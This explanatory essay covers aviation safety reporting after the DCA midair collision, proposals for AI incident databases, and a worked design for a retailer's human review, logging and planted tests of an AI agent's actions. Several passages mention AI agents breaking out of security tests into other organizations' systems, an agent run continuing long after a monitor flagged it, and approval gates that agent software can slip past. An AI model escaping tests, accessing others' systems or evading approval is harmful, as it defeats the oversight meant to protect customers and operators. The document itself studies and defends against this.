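Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that airline pilots had filed 85 reports through a separate protected program about close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. NASA's system had received a report in July 2015 about a near miss between a helicopter and an airplane circling to land on runway 33. The airliner in the DCA collision was making the same approach almost ten years later when the helicopter hit it.

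Controllers at the airport had a protected program of their own and filed 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. After a near miss in 2013, a group of them proposed moving the helicopter route, but the FAA didn't move it. They also asked for warnings about "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, which the FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concluded that the FAA had neither analyzed the data sufficiently nor acted in time.

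The warning before the TWA crash never left the airline, but in 2025 the warnings had reached the agency that could act on them, so collecting reports wasn't enough. The controllers' 40 or so reports a year suggest that people may keep filing even when they see few results, at least if they are protected. A high number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a reporting system works.

In the Army, by contrast, pilots in the helicopter's brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Investigators found a generally non-punitive climate in the unit, and staff said they felt comfortable raising concerns, so fear of punishment probably wasn't the main obstacle. The pilots gave no reason. Homendy cites research in which pilots said they didn't report hazards because of the effort, the possible consequences and doubts that a report would change anything.

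The brigade also had few people to read reports. Until shortly before the accident, it had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. Pilots regarded safety paperwork as mainly the job of their company's safety officer. Either the short staffing or the pilots' attitude could explain the lack of reports, and the NTSB recommended that the Army survey its pilots to find out.

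The evidence on whether FAA staff fear filing reports is mixed. Controllers at the airport told investigators they were comfortable doing so. But according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, the board also heard that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". A formal promise of protection does less good if a local manager can make life unpleasant for people who file reports.

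### What the reports leave out

Voluntary reports alone are not enough to estimate how often something happens. Different measures can give very different results, as the NTSB's figures for the area around Reagan National show.

| Measure | Monthly average |
|---|---|
| Airline pilots' reports of close calls with helicopters | 1.5 |
| Helicopters on two nearby routes passing within 500 feet of an airplane | 5.6 |
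| Cockpit alarms telling a pilot how to avoid another aircraft | 15 |
| Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

The measures cover different periods and count different things, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a reporting rate. Pilots may not have noticed some encounters, and may have seen no danger in others because they had the helicopter in sight. But anyone who relied on the pilots' reports alone would have badly underestimated how often aircraft came close together.

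The reports also aren't a random sample of what goes wrong. The waiver encourages pilots to report violations that the FAA might discover, and gives them less reason to report a hazard that involved no violation. A pilot who wants the waiver also has a reason to describe his mistake as inadvertent. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA doesn't verify the reports. They still help show how a mistake happened, since even a pilot who files only for protection has to explain it.

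Deliberate violations fall outside the waiver, so the system does little to expose people who break rules on purpose. It also deletes reporters' names and doesn't verify reports, which makes it poorly suited to an employee who thinks her company is hiding a danger. She needs a whistleblower channel that investigates her claim and protects her from her employer.

It is also unclear how many accidents the system has prevented. NASA says such numbers are "unknowable". Researchers could study what happened after particular alerts, but it would be hard to tell which of the corrected hazards would have caused a crash.

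### AI systems that borrow the idea

Several groups have tried to bring this kind of reporting to AI. Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. His *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) traces the idea to aviation and nuclear power, which systematically collect their failures. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) that AI databases without legal guarantees of confidentiality mostly collect incidents the media have already covered. It proposes a confidential national hub, modeled partly on NASA's system, with a form that requires as little information as possible.

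FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, lets anyone report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system and is meant to send the report to every organization that needs it. At launch it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*), so it was too early to judge its use.

The most detailed proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which companies including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike drafted after AI agents broke out of security tests and got into other organizations' systems. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as an example to learn from. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what members would have to do. In August 2026 SAFE was still a draft open for comment, so there was no record of its use.

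| | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals | Member organizations |
| What they report | Any safety concern, but not crimes or accidents | Unauthorized access, breaches of confidential data and certain near misses |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | Four business days for a first confidential report |
| Protection | No fine or suspension, under four conditions | No formal safe harbor |
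| Who runs it | A public agency that can't punish reporters | An independent body representing the industry and others, with governments as observers |

An Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE is modeled on NASA's system, and compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. But investigators use flight recorders after accidents, and NASA's system refers accidents to the NTSB. SAFE is closer to an accident investigation in that it would ask companies to preserve prompts, permissions and records of what the agent did. It would also ask the company to report, whereas people report their own mistakes directly to NASA. An engineer who gave an agent too much access would have to tell her employer first, and the draft, as Axios describes it, offers her no protection.

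Accascina supports SAFE but objects that it has no neutral public institution to play NASA's role. He wants reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, with narrow exceptions that the company involved can't decide alone. A reader replied that pilots file reports because they get limited immunity, which lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies. The reader also pointed out that controllers can see an aircraft on radar, while outsiders often learn what an AI agent did only if its developer tells them. A company that doesn't expect anyone to find out about an incident has less reason to report it in exchange for immunity.

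An employer with a good audit log can give employees a stronger reason to report mistakes. The online retailer could discover a wrongly approved refund from its own records, so a supervisor would benefit from a promise not to punish her if she reported the mistake first. But if the retailer has only three supervisors, removing her name from the report won't do much to hide who wrote it.

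## A worked design for approving and recording an AI agent's actions

The online retailer is invented, and its numbers are rounded for simplicity. Suppose its agent takes 1,000 actions a day, such as looking up orders, answering customers and paying refunds. Ten of those actions would do serious harm if they went ahead, for example a $900 refund to a thief who has taken over a customer's account.

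### How much one supervisor can review

A supervisor who spent 30 seconds on each of the 1,000 actions would need eight hours and 20 minutes without a break, and she would probably catch very little at that speed. If she did only as well as the testers who stopped 13.6% of a coding agent's dangerous commands, she would stop one or two of the ten.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the time reviewers have. It cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after some promotions. With less time, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

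The retailer should therefore have her look at fewer actions for longer. Fifty actions at five minutes each take four hours and ten minutes.

### Choosing the fifty

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The retailer could sort by reversibility and by reach, which is how many people or how much money an action affects.

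| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Reach | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | One customer | Runs |
| Refund $40 to the original card | Rarely | One customer, small sum | Runs after an automatic check |
| Refund $640 to a new card | Rarely | One customer, large sum | Supervisor |
| Email 5,000 customers | No | Thousands of customers | Supervisor |
| Export all card numbers | No | Every customer | The agent has no permission |

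The sorting program has to add up related actions, so that a split refund still reaches the supervisor.

Suppose nine of the ten dangerous actions are among the fifty she sees, and she stops 80% of those nine. On an average day she stops 10 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2 dangerous actions, a result that depends as much on the sorting as on her. Of the other 2.8, she wrongly approves 1.8 and never sees the remaining one.

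| Dangerous actions sent to her | Her catch rate | Stopped | Not stopped by her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 80% | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 80% | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 of 10 | 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 9 of 10 | 40% | 3.6 | 6.4 |

If the sorting finds only half of the ten dangerous actions, even a perfect supervisor can stop only five. The retailer could sort more cautiously and send her 100 actions that include all ten, but in the same four hours she would have only about two and a half minutes for each. She would then have to catch 72% of the dangerous ones to do as well as before.

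Two systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

The assumed 80% catch rate may be optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made a mistake the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes (39%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on the others. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair, but five minutes may still be too short for a hard case. However, the task was harder than judging a refund because the mistakes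 were hidden in code.

### Setting a limit on the queue

If the agent's work doubles, the supervisor's queue doubles too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum review load for each person. When the queue exceeds that limit, the company has to slow the agent down, pause its less important work or add reviewers. The retailer might set the limit at 60 requests a day, or five hours of review, and hold any further requests until the next day.

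Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens without a limit. In one version, the reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. Sending her all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending her only 64% of the actions let 42% through. These results depend on the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers, but they show that extra review can let more dangerous actions through if people tire in roughly this way.

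Turan also had three AI-simulated reviewers label the actions, and they agreed only moderately on which were risky. Real supervisors may disagree too, so the retailer should give them worked examples of actions it considers dangerous.

### What the supervisor sees and does

Suppose the agent wants to pay the $640 refund to a new card. The screen shows the exact amount and card, the customer's messages, the order history and the rule that sent the request to her. The order history comes straight from the retailer's database, not from the agent's summary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop helps only if that person can independently see what is happening.

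For the largest requests, she records her first opinion before the screen shows the agent's reasons. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends this where a shallow check is likely and harmful, and cites an experiment with 199 people in which steps that made them think first reduced overreliance on AI advice. Such steps take time, so the retailer shouldn't add them to all fifty requests.

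The reviewer can approve the refund, refuse it, change it or ask a colleague. Approving and refusing both require one line of explanation, so neither is the easier way to clear the queue. Her manager doesn't see how often she refuses refunds, and a refund she delays doesn't count against her team's targets.

When she refuses, the agent receives her reason, a feature that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes. The software also blocks any other payment on that order until she clears it, so the agent can't try to make the payment another way.

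### Absence and urgent work

Each shift has one named reviewer and one named deputy. Gaube and colleagues developed a template for documenting who oversees an AI system. When they tried it on a hiring example, they found that each of two official overseers might leave the job to the other.

If neither person answers within two hours, the request stays on hold and the agent continues with other work. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a request likewise ends or waits when time runs out. Approving it automatically would give a thief a reason to submit requests when the approvers are likely to be away.

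Some requests can't wait for the full review. If a customer is stranded abroad because the retailer charged her card twice, the duty manager can approve the refund immediately. Following Jarmak's advice for emergency bypasses, the manager records a reason, the scope of the approval and the evidence available at the time, and someone else reviews the approval the next working day. Staff then have no need to hide approvals given by phone, and the retailer can count how often they use this route and conclude that the normal one is too slow if they use it every day.

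### Testing whether a refusal stops the action

A refusal is useless if the software goes ahead anyway. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions an agent wasn't allowed to make. Jarmak's later audit found that some scripts skipped the approval step when a component was missing, and that commands could get past the gate unchecked. An action could therefore bypass the person who was meant to approve it, and the system might still show it as approved.

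Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, found the same fault in other people's software. They took public workflows from n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and ran each one twice, once with "Approve" and once with "Reject". In four of the 59 workflows they could compare, the action happened after a rejection. One published a social media post without checking which button the reviewer had pressed. Another followed its rejection path correctly but recorded the status as "Approved". All four would have passed an inspection that only checked whether an approval gate was present.

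Four of 59 is 6.8%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 16.2%. The researchers chose workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so this rate isn't an estimate of how common the fault is in companies.

Software can also fail to carry out an approved action. In tests of CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, 336 of 672 approved actions never happened after the program paused and resumed. A supervisor who sees approved refunds fail to go out will probably start paying them some other way.

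An approval can also go out of date. In four tests of another toolkit, a person approved a transfer on condition that enough money remained in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, and the transfer went ahead all four times. The retailer's software therefore has to check the order again immediately before paying.

The retailer can test its gate in a copy of the system that uses fake money. Staff refuse one refund request, let another expire, change an amount after approval, and switch off the approval service while a request is waiting. After each step they check the payment records, because the approval screen may be wrong. They repeat the tests whenever the software changes.

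They should also time how long it takes to stop an agent that is already working. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a 2026 Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

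### The log

The software writes most of the log, because supervisors have little time and the agent's actions already pass through it. Each entry records:

- the exact action, the time and the version of the agent
- the rule that sent it to a supervisor or let it through
- what the approval screen displayed
- who decided, what they decided and their one-line reason
- whether the action ran, and any later reversal or complaint

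The log includes requests that expired or that the agent abandoned. Jarmak warns that leaving these out makes a system look more acceptable than it is.

A supervisor can use a free-text field to explain exceptions, such as a refund she thinks is fair but the rules don't allow. Otherwise, she can leave it blank.

Omar, an internal auditor, reviews the log each week. He rechecks 20 randomly chosen approvals, which takes about 100 minutes at five minutes each, and reads every exception and emergency approval. He must answer each exception within a week, even if only to say that nothing will change. He can ask the engineers to change a sorting rule, and the log records their response.

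The supervisors can also search the log for similar cases, which should make hard decisions quicker. The log protects a supervisor who approved a bad refund because the screen showed her the wrong order history.

The retailer promises not to discipline anyone for a refusal, a slow review or an honest mistake that appears in the log. Like protected reporting in aviation, the promise doesn't cover crimes, so a supervisor who approves refunds to her own card can still lose her job. A supervisor's manager can't search the log for her breaks or speed.

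### Measuring the catch rate with planted tests

The retailer can replace the assumed 80% with a measurement by planting dangerous requests among the real ones. Pistillo and colleagues recommend similar tests for AI companies, citing precedents in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but doesn't disclose to them. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well the human reviewers at AI companies perform.

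Suppose the retailer plants one request each working day for four weeks, and the supervisors stop 17 of the 20, or 85%. Luck matters a lot with so few tests, and the exact 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from roughly 62% to 97%. At 62%, they would stop 17 or more in about one of every 40 such months, and at 97% they would stop 17 or fewer about as rarely. If nine dangerous actions reach the supervisors each day, a catch rate in this range means they stop between 5.6 and 8.7 of them on average.

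The interval is even wider when the proportion is near 50%. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, report that an AI reviewer found a material problem in eight of 20 pieces of work (40%), with an exact confidence interval from 19.1% to 63.9%.

More tests would narrow the range, but slowly. Stopping 85 of 100 would put it at about 76% to 91%, and at one test a day that would take five months. By then the retailer may have a new agent or new staff.

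Twenty tests are too few to judge individuals. If one of the three supervisors gets seven tests and stops five, the interval for her stop rate runs from about 29% to 96%. The retailer should publish only the team's result and keep it out of performance reviews.

The sorting program needs its own tests because the supervisor can't stop a dangerous action that the program doesn't send her. An auditor who rechecked 20 random actions a day from the 950 that skip her would find the one dangerous action among them about once in 48 days. The retailer can instead run 300 known dangerous actions through the program in an afternoon. If the program sends 270 of them to the supervisor, its estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 93%.

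All these intervals account only for chance. If the planted requests are easier to spot than real fraud, the true catch rate will be lower than the measured one, however many tests the retailer runs.

### The costs of planting

Supervisors may see planted tests as traps, so the retailer should tell them beforehand that the tests exist, how it will use the results and who can see them. Supervisors could help write the tests, though not the ones they will face. Some may still resent being tested, and the retailer should drop the tests if they make supervisors refuse valid refunds out of fear.

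People also learn to recognize tests. If every planted request comes from a customer with no order history, supervisors will stop those requests and learn nothing about real fraud. Altered copies of past cases would be harder to spot. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers do in practice, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

Each test takes five minutes, or 2% of the supervisor's daily review time, away from real requests. She may also try to phone a customer who doesn't exist, so the software should reveal the test as soon as she makes a decision or tries to contact the customer. It must also block payment of a planted refund if she approves it.

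Telling her that she missed a test may make her more attentive, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. People who left a hidden mistake in place were also highly confident in their work 79% of the time, so asking supervisors how well they are doing can't replace the tests.

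### How well the evidence supports each choice

| Choice | Main support | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Review fewer actions for longer | Field study | The evidence comes from patent examiners |
| Sort by reversibility and reach | Judgement | Nobody has compared it with other ways of sorting |
| Limit each person's daily reviews | Judgement | Turan's result is a simulation |
| Record an opinion before seeing the agent's reasons | Experiment | The participants were taking advice, not approving actions |
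| Make refusing as easy as approving | Field study | Polish counselors also had other reasons not to overrule the program |
| Hold requests when nobody answers, with an open emergency route | Judgement | The right waiting time depends on the business |
| Test that a refusal stops the action | Experiment | It shows that the fault exists, not how common it is |
| Let software write most of the log | Field study | Truckers' electronic logs improved compliance with hours rules but didn't clearly reduce crashes |
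| Name a reader who has to reply | Judgement | Monitoring of hand-washing faded over time, but nobody tested a reader who replies |
| Limit the use of the log for discipline | Field study | Pilots get protection together with other benefits |
| Measure the catch rate with planted tests | Experiment | Tests can measure review without improving it |
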